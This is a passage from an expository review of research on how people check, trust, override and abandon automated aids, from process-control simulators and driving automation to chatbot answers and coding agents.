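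The other quantities matter as much as the aid's accuracy. The cost of checking includes whatever the operator leaves undone meanwhile, so it rises when she is busy. Her chance of spotting an error falls if she opens readings without taking them in, as some AutoCAMS participants seem to have done. With L at 500 seconds throughout:

| Situation | p | s | c | Average saving | Does a check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
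| Accurate aid | 0.02 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| Less accurate aid | 0.05 | 0.9 | 10 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Less accurate aid, busy operator | 0.05 | 0.9 | 30 | 22.5 | No |
| Less accurate aid, inattentive check | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10 | 11.25 | Barely |

An operator who checks on a quiet afternoon but stops when three alarms sound may therefore be following the rule exactly. An inattentive operator gains little from her checks, so she would do better to read more carefully than to check more often.

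The rule also shows why an incomplete check can be efficient. Suppose the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the operator's first check finds no problem, the chance that the aid is wrong falls to about 0.5 per cent. A second, independent and equally good check would then save only about 2.4 seconds on average, so she should stop. A score based on a list of every useful reading would rate her checking as only half complete.

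*Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) supports the general point. It models how people might search for information when an automated recommendation could be wrong, and concludes that it makes sense to adapt the strategy to the reliability of the information. Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model seems to conflict with this, as its best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. But a threshold rule can lead to the same decision at two quite different error rates. With the figures above, the operator should check an aid whether it is wrong 12.5 per cent or 44 per cent of the time, roughly the two rates in their experiment. Something similar may explain their result, although looking repeatedly at a gauge is a different problem from deciding whether to check one output.

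### What the rule leaves out

The operator seldom knows p and has to estimate it from experience, which includes only the errors she notices. If she never checks, a mistaken diagnosis that does no immediate harm will seem correct. Even thorough checking takes time to produce a good estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that an aid's error rate is below the break-even point of 2.2 per cent, she would need to verify about 134 outputs in a row without finding an error. Early checks therefore help her learn whether checking less later would be justified, a benefit the rule omits.

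An average error rate can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose an aid is wrong in 0.5 per cent of easy cases and 15.5 per cent of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. Its overall error rate is 2 per cent, and at that rate a check takes more time than it saves on average. But checking a hard case saves about 70 seconds on average, while checking an easy one saves about two. The operator should therefore check only the hard cases, if she can tell them apart from the easy ones. An observer who recorded only that she checked a tenth of the outputs might wrongly conclude that she was checking too little.

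The rule is harder to apply to rare catastrophes, although it covers them in principle. If the aid makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 outputs, and the loss is equivalent to a million seconds, a check saves 90 seconds on average and is well worth making. But an operator may work for years without seeing such an error, and will tend to treat its probability as zero. An average loss is also a poor guide when a single error could kill someone, since the minutes saved on thousands of other days do not make up for a death. And the operator often has to do the checking herself, while passengers or patients suffer the loss.

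The economics paper *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who have to plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. In the model, people are unprepared for an event when it is improbable and when the right response to it has little to do with the right response in normal times. Automation failures often fit that description, so an operator can be unprepared for one because of limited attention alone, without being lazy or overtrusting.

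Checking can be useful even when the aid is right. An operator who traces a diagnosis through the readings also learns what state the plant is in and practises a skill she may need if the aid breaks down. If b is this benefit, checking is worthwhile when psL + b exceeds c. In the example where the aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a benefit worth just over one second would be enough to make checking worthwhile.

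The rule also assumes that a check never casts doubt on a correct output. A faulty gauge could lead the operator to reject a sound diagnosis, so the formula overstates the value of checking.

### Where controllers and other monitors look

Some air traffic controllers have an aid that predicts conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. They can rely on its warnings or keep studying the radar display. Metzger and Parasuraman used an eye tracker to study this behaviour in 2005. Merritt and colleagues report that people in that study who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than people who caught them. Wickens and others found much the same in a 2005 study.

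These results support the view that complacency is a shift of attention, but they do not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. The researchers counted people as complacent because they had missed an error, but even among ideal monitors, those who happened to look less at the relevant place would miss more errors. The gaze data therefore help explain the misses but do not show that anyone should have looked more.

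An out-of-view display does not seem to be the only reason people miss automation failures. According to Merritt and colleagues, two teams in 1997 moved the automated monitoring task to the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures. Someone concentrating on the steering may glance at a central display often without paying attention to what it shows.

A better test is whether people look most often where checking is most useful. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 participants supervised several automated displays, with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. If the displays were otherwise alike, the least reliable one needed the most attention, since it was wrong six times as often as the most reliable. Participants instead looked about equally at all three, and detected roughly the same share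 of failures at each level of reliability.

The even spread of looks is evidence of inefficiency even without a figure for the ideal number of looks. If people caught a similar share of failures on each display, moving some looks from the most reliable display to the least reliable would probably have caught more failures for the same effort. The judgement of inefficiency also assumes that errors on each display were equally serious. The article interprets the even spread as "system-wide trust", in which people judge a group of automated displays as a whole. Participants also failed to notice about 2.5 times as many of the automation's misses as its false alarms. A false alarm draws people's attention, whereas they can notice a miss only if they are already looking.

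Someone who does look may still depend on automation. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people did a simulated air traffic control task with two automated aids, the simpler of which only highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. They were worse at noticing failures of the more advanced aid when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. Under the cost rule, a check against a second aid has a low s if both aids tend to fail together.

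### Drivers' eyes and drivers' trust

Cars provide the largest body of gaze data. A partly automated (Level 2) car controls steering and speed in certain conditions, but the driver has to stay vigilant and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do other things, such as texting or using the radio, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ from that in manual driving.

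The individual studies vary more than this summary suggests. Vasta and Biondi describe one by Gonçalves and others in which drivers concentrated their gaze on the road equally with and without automation. In another, by Gaspar and Carney, drivers took slightly longer glances at the touchscreen with automation, but did not spend more total time looking away from the road. For safety, the length of each glance may matter more than the total. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 61 metres during a two-second glance and about 306 metres during a ten-second one. A hazard therefore has much longer to develop unseen during one ten-second glance than during any of five two-second glances, although the total time is the same.

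These studies use manual driving as their standard, which is questionable in the same way as comparing automated with manual monitoring. A driver who steers by hand needs to watch the lane constantly, so she might reasonably watch it less when the car is steering. But she may need to watch the road as much as before to notice a stopped lorry that the car has not detected. The meta-analysis shows that drivers look away more often, but to show that they look away too often, researchers would have to estimate how likely the car is to miss a hazard and how quickly a driver could respond after looking up. Studies of drivers taking back control are relevant to estimating that response time.

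Looking away from the road can reflect trust in the car without meaning that the driver checks too little. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people used a simulated Level 3 car, which drives itself without constant supervision but may ask the driver to take over. Those who trusted it more looked longer and more often at displays inside the vehicle, and turned to a tablet sooner. This would be worrying in a Level 2 car, which the driver must supervise constantly, but it could reflect well-founded trust in a Level 3 car, where the driver may look at a tablet while the car is driving.

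In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, people who trusted the automation more left longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34, or about 12 per cent of the variation) and detected fewer failures (−0.39, or about 15 per cent). The length of the gaps predicted detection better than trust did (−0.57, or about 32 per cent). Recording an operator's gaze is therefore a better way to predict whether she will catch a failure than asking how much she trusts the automation.

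People can look at automation less even when they trust it less. Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, describes earlier experiments in which a manual tracking task was made harder, and participants then looked less often at the automated monitoring task and reported trusting the automation less. They apparently looked away because the tracking needed more of their attention. An observer with only the gaze record would have mistaken their overload for trust.

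## How often people check the output of chatbots and coding tools

An operator checking a diagnosis in the AutoCAMS simulation had a short list of readings to open, but a person checking a chatbot's answer has no set list. The answer may make a dozen claims, some of them wrong, and the person can check all of them, one or none. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that partly correct text complicates the usual ways of measuring over-reliance. Researchers first have to decide what to count, because a checking rate of 50 per cent could mean that a person checked every claim in half of the answers or half of the claims in every answer.

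### What counts as a check, and what logs miss

A user can check a factual answer by opening a source the chatbot cites, looking the fact up elsewhere, or asking the chatbot again. A programmer can check code by reading it before accepting it, or by running it on inputs whose correct results she knows.

Asking a chatbot again is usually a weak check, because the second answer comes from the same system as the first. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then returned to the same questions with examples of follow-up prompts. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases and changed from wrong to right in the other three. Tests that a coding tool writes for its own code have a similar weakness, because they may repeat an error in the tool's interpretation of the task.

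Researchers mostly count checks from logs, the records that software keeps of clicks, keystrokes and commands. Each kind of check leaves a different trace:

| Check | What a log can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a cited source | The click | Whether the person read the relevant passage |
| Searching elsewhere | Nothing, unless it covers the whole browser | The entire check |
| Asking again | The follow-up message | Whether the person compared the answers |
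| Running tests | The run and its result | Whether the tests could have exposed the error |
| Reading a code change | How long it was on screen | Whether the person was reading or making coffee |

People also check answers against what they already know, which logs don't record. If a geography teacher checks a correct answer about Brazil from memory and accepts it without opening a source, she looks the same in the log as someone who accepts every answer unchecked. Logs can also overstate how much people check, because someone can open a source without taking it in, as some people did with the AutoCAMS readings.

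### Equal accuracy, unequal checking

Many researchers avoid these problems by measuring outcomes instead. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. In this literature, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both are outcome measures, whereas a checking rate is a process measure that describes what the person did before deciding.

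Suppose two people each ask a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions, and it gets four of them wrong. Both people accept 15 of the 16 right answers and one of the four wrong ones, so both end up with 18 correct answers. But one person opened a source for every answer, while the other opened none and rejected the four answers that sounded odd. If the chatbot starts making mistakes that sound plausible, the second person will probably accept them.

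Outcome measures, like other error counts, miss careless use when the chatbot is right. They also require known correct answers, which are rarely available in real work. Researchers can measure checking whether the output is right or wrong, but they need outcomes to tell whether checking helps, so the most informative studies record both.

### Who clicks on a chatbot's sources

The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* did record both. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions online, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The questions were hard enough that a pilot group did worse than chance. Each question came with a prewritten answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included three links to real,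 mostly accurate sources. Participants received no feedback and were told not to search the web themselves.

When there were sources, participants opened at least one 26 per cent of the time, but few participants were close to that average. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 did so at all four opportunities and account for more than half of the times anyone opened one.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still answered incorrectly most of the time, but they were right more often (37 per cent) than those who had sources and didn't open them (24 per cent). The 13-point difference may overstate the benefit of opening a source, because people who choose to do so may be more careful anyway.

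Sources were assigned at random, which allows a fairer comparison. Adding them to a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 22 to 32 per cent without an explanation, and from 17 to 23 per cent with one. This is the effect of offering sources to everyone, including the majority who never opened them.

Checking also took time. Participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source, compared with 1.1 minutes when they did not, and their overall accuracy was 60 per cent compared with 49 per cent. If opening a source caused the whole difference, each additional correct answer took about nine extra minutes. They earned a flat $3.75 for a session that typically lasted 15 minutes, so by the cost rule many of them had little reason to open a source, whereas a patient looking up a drug dose would have much more.

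In the small study with ChatGPT, people opened sources 64 per cent of the time when sources were available. They were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher, which may have led them to open sources more often than they would have alone.

Explanations seemed to satisfy people whether or not they were true. When Theta gave a correct answer with neither explanation nor sources, 71 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question. With an explanation, 28 per cent did, and with both an explanation and sources, 13 per cent. For wrong answers the figures were 65, 28 and 26 per cent. Participants never saw a reply, so these questions show that they wanted to know more, not that they completed a check. When given both an explanation and sources, participants wrote questions about wrong answers twice as often as about correct ones, which suggests that some had noticed a problem. They rejected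 wrong answers 30 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 17 per cent of the time when it was consistent.

### Evidence without a verdict

Showing people evidence can be more useful than showing them a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Some worked unaided, while others saw various combinations of an AI fact-checker's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The most informative comparison covers the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least certain.

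On these sentences, workers were right 69 per cent of the time unaided and 73 per cent of the time with search results and quoted evidence. The evidence raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. When workers also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86 per cent where the verdict was right but fell below the unaided level where it was wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

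These outcome measures are consistent with people reading the evidence less carefully once they have a verdict, but also with people reading all of it and then deferring to the verdict.

The benefit also faded with practice. By a later round, workers' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 per cent. Evidence alone no longer improved their judgements of the difficult sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence score made those judgements worse. Easier access to evidence apparently helps most when people are not yet good at finding it themselves.

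### Accepting code one line at a time

Early research on AI coding tools studied completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers used GitHub Copilot, a completion tool, on short tasks and then labelled recordings of their own sessions. They spent 22.4 per cent of the time verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14 per cent writing new code. The verification figure is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from sessions averaging 12 minutes with a tool that offered small pieces of code, and the study had no comparison group working without the tool.

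The study's findings on deferred checking are less dated. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion at once and planned to examine it later, for instance because they wanted to see the whole function first. About half the time, they began verifying it immediately afterwards. Counting every instant acceptance as unchecked would therefore understate how often these programmers checked suggestions.

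Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, looked for better signals by planting errors. They built Clover, a completion tool that suggests one line at a time, and gave it to 55 first-year programming students for an hour-long exercise. Without the students' knowledge, they made some suggestions wrong, such as a line that counted down where the student needed to count up. Accepting a wrong suggestion without changing it counted as a failed attention check.

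Students who pressed the Tab key to accept a larger share of suggestions tended to fail more of these checks (a rank correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because someone who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept most of the planted errors, however hard she is thinking. A stronger test would be whether students accepted the planted lines less often than the genuine ones.

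Time spent looking was a weaker signal. Students who paused longer before acting on a suggestion failed somewhat fewer checks (−0.26), but a long pause can mean careful thought, confusion or a conversation with a neighbour, and a skilled programmer may pause only briefly because they recognise a bad line immediately. Students who ran their program more often, which teachers usually encourage, tended to pause for less time (−0.47). Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and relied on running the code to find mistakes. Running the code does check a suggestion, but only after the student has accepted it.

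Students accepted lines with the Tab key but left only about half of them unchanged, immediately editing or deleting the rest. Counting key presses alone would have missed these changes.

### Checking an agent's work

Programmers now often delegate whole tasks to agents, which explore a codebase, edit several files and run tests with little supervision. The user may first see the result as a finished change rather than as a series of small suggestions to accept or refuse.

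AI coding tools have changed what checking involves. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and they described moving from writing code to supervising it. Verification took up a larger share of their work, but they did not report reviewing more code, so the share may have grown mainly because writing took less effort. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 16 programmers left the writing to an AI, and 11 of them then checked by hand whether the code was sound and followed the approach they had in mind. Without AI, programmers had checked in shorter and more frequent bursts as they worked.

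*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether such checks succeed. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of required checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The instructions explained that passing did not guarantee correct code.

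One hidden fault made a program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the fault. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 usable tasks with a hidden fault:

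| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants checked the agent's work in 92 per cent of tasks but fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants fixed 26 of the 35 faults for which they had produced revealing evidence, but only two of the other 36, both by other routes.

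Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked. In the second half they made extra checks about as often as before (in 91 per cent of tasks, compared with 92 per cent), but they fixed 51 per cent of the hidden faults, up from 28 per cent. More of their checks addressed the task's specific requirements, and they understood the results better. Some also learned from the feedback that the study contained traps, so the improvement may be larger than it would be at work. The faults varied greatly in difficulty, and participants fixed 75 per cent of those in the billing task but only 8 per cent of those in the hardest task.

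Participants usually did not realise when they had missed the hidden fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing in the successful tasks, about 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent. They probably spent some of that time reading and thinking, which an activity log would record as inactivity. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

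### How the interface changes the rate

Some coding agents present a plan for approval before they write any code. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners about these plans, and six described skimming them, limiting their reading time or moving on without stopping to review them. One had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent under five minutes on a plan but later read the finished code line by line, so a researcher who logged only the plan review would have judged that person careless.

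Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, an interface that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on particular parts of it. Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, although these times include waiting for the agent to make revisions. With Waypoint, developers made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with six without it, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with seven.

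The extra review did not measurably improve correctness, because even the 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan passed every test of the required behaviour. So did the programs that agents wrote from all 32 approved plans. The tests were incomplete, however, and one program passed them all despite lacking the web and mobile features in its plan. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 specific requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, against 11 of 18 for ordinary plans. This comparison is only suggestive, because the requests differed between the two conditions.

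### The effort of verification

Checking AI output can be hard work even when the tool makes the job feel easier. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, a 2026 study of programmers trying to understand unfamiliar code, found that AI help raised their workload, whatever the length of the code or their level of experience. The study attributes this to programmers having to compare the AI's account of the code with their own understanding, as well as read the code itself. *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links the effort of checking to stress and fatigue.

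Responsibility can keep people checking output despite the effort. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported going through results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it", and found the work harder with AI than without. Someone who had the same opinion of the tool but wasn't accountable for the results might have stopped checking sooner.

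Better tools can reduce the effort of checking code. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), programmers who could use AI-generated tests to judge suggested code reported less mental demand than those without them. The tests gave them something concrete to reason about and left fewer suggestions to evaluate. But lower reported effort does not necessarily mean that programmers catch more errors, and those who find checking easier may also stop earlier.

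### Is checking independent of trust?

Trust may influence checking less than researchers have assumed. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) argues that frequent chatbot users check answers as a routine, like proofreading, whether or not they trust the system. Pyae surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly young and mostly students. About 67 per cent agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and 37 per cent agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers. The correlation between the two was 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.17. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked its response.

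The near-zero correlation depends partly on five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, as people do when they are not reading them. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12, with a range from −0.28 to 0.04. That is compatible with no relationship, but it leans in the direction the traditional view predicts. Pyae also measured trust and checking with one question each, and the noise in single questions tends to hide a relationship. However, even a correlation of −0.28 would mean that trust accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in reported checking.

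A more serious weakness is that the survey recorded what people say they do. Only about a tenth of Pyae's respondents disagreed that they double-check, whereas 61 per cent of participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source. The groups and tasks differed, and Theta's users could not search elsewhere, so the figures do not contradict each other. But some of Pyae's respondents may count rereading the answer as double-checking.

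The wording of the question could also hide an effect of trust, because the question was about information that people act on. A distrustful user may ignore a doubtful answer and so have nothing to check, while a trusting user may bring the chatbot more important work and check the answers because the work is important. Trust could then make people less likely to check any given answer without producing a correlation between trust and checking across people.

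Other evidence nevertheless suggests that trust and checking are loosely connected. *Agentic Fatigue and the Verification Gap* (2026), a blog post, describes a survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software. Of those surveyed, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 per cent always verified it before committing it to a project. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, developers reviewed plans for longer with Waypoint and also reported more trust in it. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people who had seen the aid fail early kept checking it often while their trust recovered.

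A low checking rate is poor evidence of trust. If a company's staff open only one in ten of the sources its chatbot cites, they may trust the chatbot too much, but they may also know the subject, use the answers only for rough drafts, or find the links slow and unhelpful. A warning about the chatbot's mistakes might correct excessive trust, but it wouldn't make the links faster. The company could learn more by making the links easier to use for half of the staff and warning the other half. It could then compare how often each group opened sources and how many planted errors each group caught.

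## When people stop using the tool and work by hand

A programmer who doubts a coding agent can check its work more closely, or she can stop the agent and write the code herself. The second response, called reversion to manual, is easier to observe than a check because it happens at a definite moment. People sometimes abandon aids that do the job better than they do, so giving up on an aid after it fails is not necessarily good judgement.

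### Measuring the switch

Suppose an operator works a ten-hour shift with a diagnostic aid that she can switch off. It gives wrong diagnoses two, three and four hours into the shift, and she switches it off six minutes after the third. A technician repairs it an hour after that last error, and she switches it on again two hours after the repair. Researchers could describe her behaviour with four measures:

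| Measure | Her result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time under manual control | 29% | She wanted the practice |
| Delay between a failure and the switch | 6 minutes from the third error, over 2 hours from the first | She did not notice the first two errors |
| Number of failures before switching | 3 | She was too busy to take over earlier |
| Delay before using the aid again | 2 hours after the repair | Nobody told her about the repair |

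The share of time does not show when she switched. A colleague could rely on the aid through all three errors, then switch it off for three hours while it was working well, and have almost the same share.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

The best-known experiments on the choice between automatic and manual control used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use three automatic controllers or run the plant by hand, and the experimenters introduced faults. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in all, and Lee and Moray published articles on them in 1992 and 1994.

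The first experiment showed that a fault affected trust gradually, over several trials. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the controllers. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) summarise the 1994 finding that people often forgo automation when their confidence in their own ability to do a task exceeds their trust in the automation's ability. Two operators with the same moderate trust in a controller may therefore choose differently if one is skilled at manual operation and the other is a beginner.

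A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, note that operators' use of automatic control also depended on how much they had used it before. They call this tendency to continue "inertia".

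Gao and Lee built a mathematical model of the choice. An operator's preference for automation is the difference between her trust and her self-confidence:

preference = trust − self-confidence

Her preference adjusts gradually to how well the automation is really doing. If we leave out random fluctuations and assume that she can judge both kinds of control accurately, each step is:

new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × (A − M)

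Here A is how well the automation can do the task, M is how well the operator can do it by hand, and s, between 0 and 1, is how quickly she adjusts. She switches to manual work only when her preference falls below a negative threshold, and back to the automation only when it rises above a positive one.

Suppose s is 0.5, the thresholds are −0.3 and 0.3, and her preference starts at 0.4. A fault then makes the automation much worse than manual control, and A − M falls to −0.8. Her preference drops to −0.2 and then to −0.5, so she switches to manual control at the second step. After a repair, A − M returns to 0.4. Her preference rises to −0.05, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.34, so she switches back at the fourth step. Both delays come from the same gradual adjustment, though an observer might attribute the first to complacency and the second to stubbornness.

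Gao and Lee compared their full model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated juice pasteuriser in four-minute trials. Within a trial, people mostly stayed entirely in automatic or entirely in manual control. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation across four conditions. In the condition they examined most closely, removing the threshold cut the figure to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these data, so the close fit is not an independent test of the model.

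How soon people use an aid again also depends on whether they can see that it has improved. Gao and Lee point out that an air traffic controller can watch how the radar is working without accepting its information, but people can judge a photocopier's sorting function only by using it. Someone who has stopped using an aid that can be judged only through use gets no evidence that it now works.

People who distrust automation can keep using it but monitor it more often, as operators did in Lee's fourth experiment. A researcher who recorded only switches to manual work would have missed this response.

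### Working by hand when the aid does better

People often rely too much on their own judgement and too little on an automated aid. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002, students looking for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain tended to favour their own judgement over an aid's. In follow-up studies published in 2003, students who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored some of their trust, but it also increased their reliance on the aid when that was not warranted.

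Experience outside the laboratory may also affect whether people choose automation. In Riley's experiments in the 1990s, airline pilots and students could switch automation on and off during a simple computer task, and the pilots used it more. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers as an example of disuse.

A US Army study suggests that working by hand can lower performance even among professionals. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 aviators do four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators scored about one point higher for each 10 per cent increase in automation use. Yet they used automation for a similar share of the time whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, and their trust ratings did not predict how much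 they used it.

Each trial lasted only about five minutes, which gave the aviators little chance to notice the difference in reliability. Ranes and colleagues also did not ask the aviators how confident they were in their manual control, so they could not test Lee and Moray's comparison. Patton notes that, in the little research on automation that people can turn on or off, trust and self-confidence together seem to influence use, while accuracy and task difficulty do not seem to. The kind of task did matter to the aviators. They turned on automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but in only about 25 of 68 each for communications and monitoring systems.

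Whether a quick reversion is under-reliance depends partly on how the aid fails. Suppose an aid misdiagnoses one fault in 20, and an operator working by hand misdiagnoses one in ten. If the aid's errors are independent, the aid has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one in its first 20 diagnoses. An operator who abandons it at the first error will probably do so early, and will then make twice as many mistakes as the aid would have. But if the first error comes from a stuck sensor that will spoil every later diagnosis, she is right to switch at once. The faults in Gao and Lee's pasteuriser data persisted over ten trials and grew worse, so a prompt switch made sense there.

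### When the switch is not a choice

When an aid stops working or hands the task back, the delay before a person takes over measures how quickly she can respond, not how willing she is to work without the aid. Bainbridge (1983) observes that when an operator has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process. The operator must take unusual actions to control it, so she should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average.

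For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which partly automate driving but need constant supervision. Drivers turned the automation off when they expected it to fail, but also when a passenger felt uneasy, when they wanted to enjoy driving, or when they had to park. Some disengaged it accidentally by turning the wheel too hard. Nordhoff distinguishes all these disengagements from disuse, which may last much longer.

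The automation also disengaged itself, for instance when drivers failed to monitor it. Manual driving that follows such a disengagement is a sign that the driver relied on the car too much. If a log records only when manual driving began, researchers can't tell this driver from one who sensibly took over before a hazard, so they also need to know who or what triggered each switch.

Take-over time is the usual measure for forced or urgent switches to manual driving in cars. It typically runs from when the car signals the driver to take over, or when a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes, steers or turns the automation off. Studies that start or stop timing at different moments can report different times for identical behaviour.

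Louw (2017), in *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to study what lengthens take-over time. While the car drove itself, simulated fog hid some or all of the view from some drivers, and some also had another task to do. Once the view cleared, drivers were behind another vehicle and had to decide whether they needed to take control. In critical situations, those who had been more cut off from the driving took longer to resume control, but then controlled the car no worse than the others.

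Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that drivers took longer to take over from the automation when they were using a handheld device and when they had not already experienced a take-over in the experiment. They also took longer in less urgent situations, so a long take-over time may simply mean that the driver had time to spare.

A fast first movement is equally ambiguous, because a driver may grab the wheel as soon as an alarm sounds, before she has worked out where the other vehicles are. If she swerves into an occupied lane after one second, she has done worse than a driver who looks around and brakes after two. Louw suggests that safety may depend more on how early the driver acts as a collision develops than on how quickly she takes over. A two-second response is early if the collision is eight seconds away, but late if it is three seconds away. To judge whether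 the driver understood the scene, researchers also need to record where she looked and whether her manoeuvre suited the traffic.

### Interrupting a coding agent

Coding agents offer several choices between full use and manual work. A user can approve each action, let the agent proceed without asking, interrupt it, correct it afterwards, or write the code herself. Product logs record many of these choices.

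Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. (A turn is one instruction and the work the agent does in response.)

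These users seem to have moved from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. However, the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that they were supervising more closely. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but with automatic approval she has to interrupt the agent, so the same objection now counts as an interruption.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5 per cent of turns. This rate was stable over the months of data collection, while the share of sessions in which agents wrote almost all the committed code (the code saved to the project) rose from under 20 per cent to over 50 per cent. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about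 46 per cent of prompts.

The stable rate is compatible with Anthropic's finding because it covers a changing group of users over time, not the same people as they gained experience.

In a quarter of the sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves. These sessions can't simply be counted as reversions to manual work, because many people used the agent to understand code, find bugs or manage versions, and may never have wanted it to write anything. True reversions may be missing from the data. If a developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, the session was not saved with a commit and did not enter the dataset.

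### Approving actions without looking

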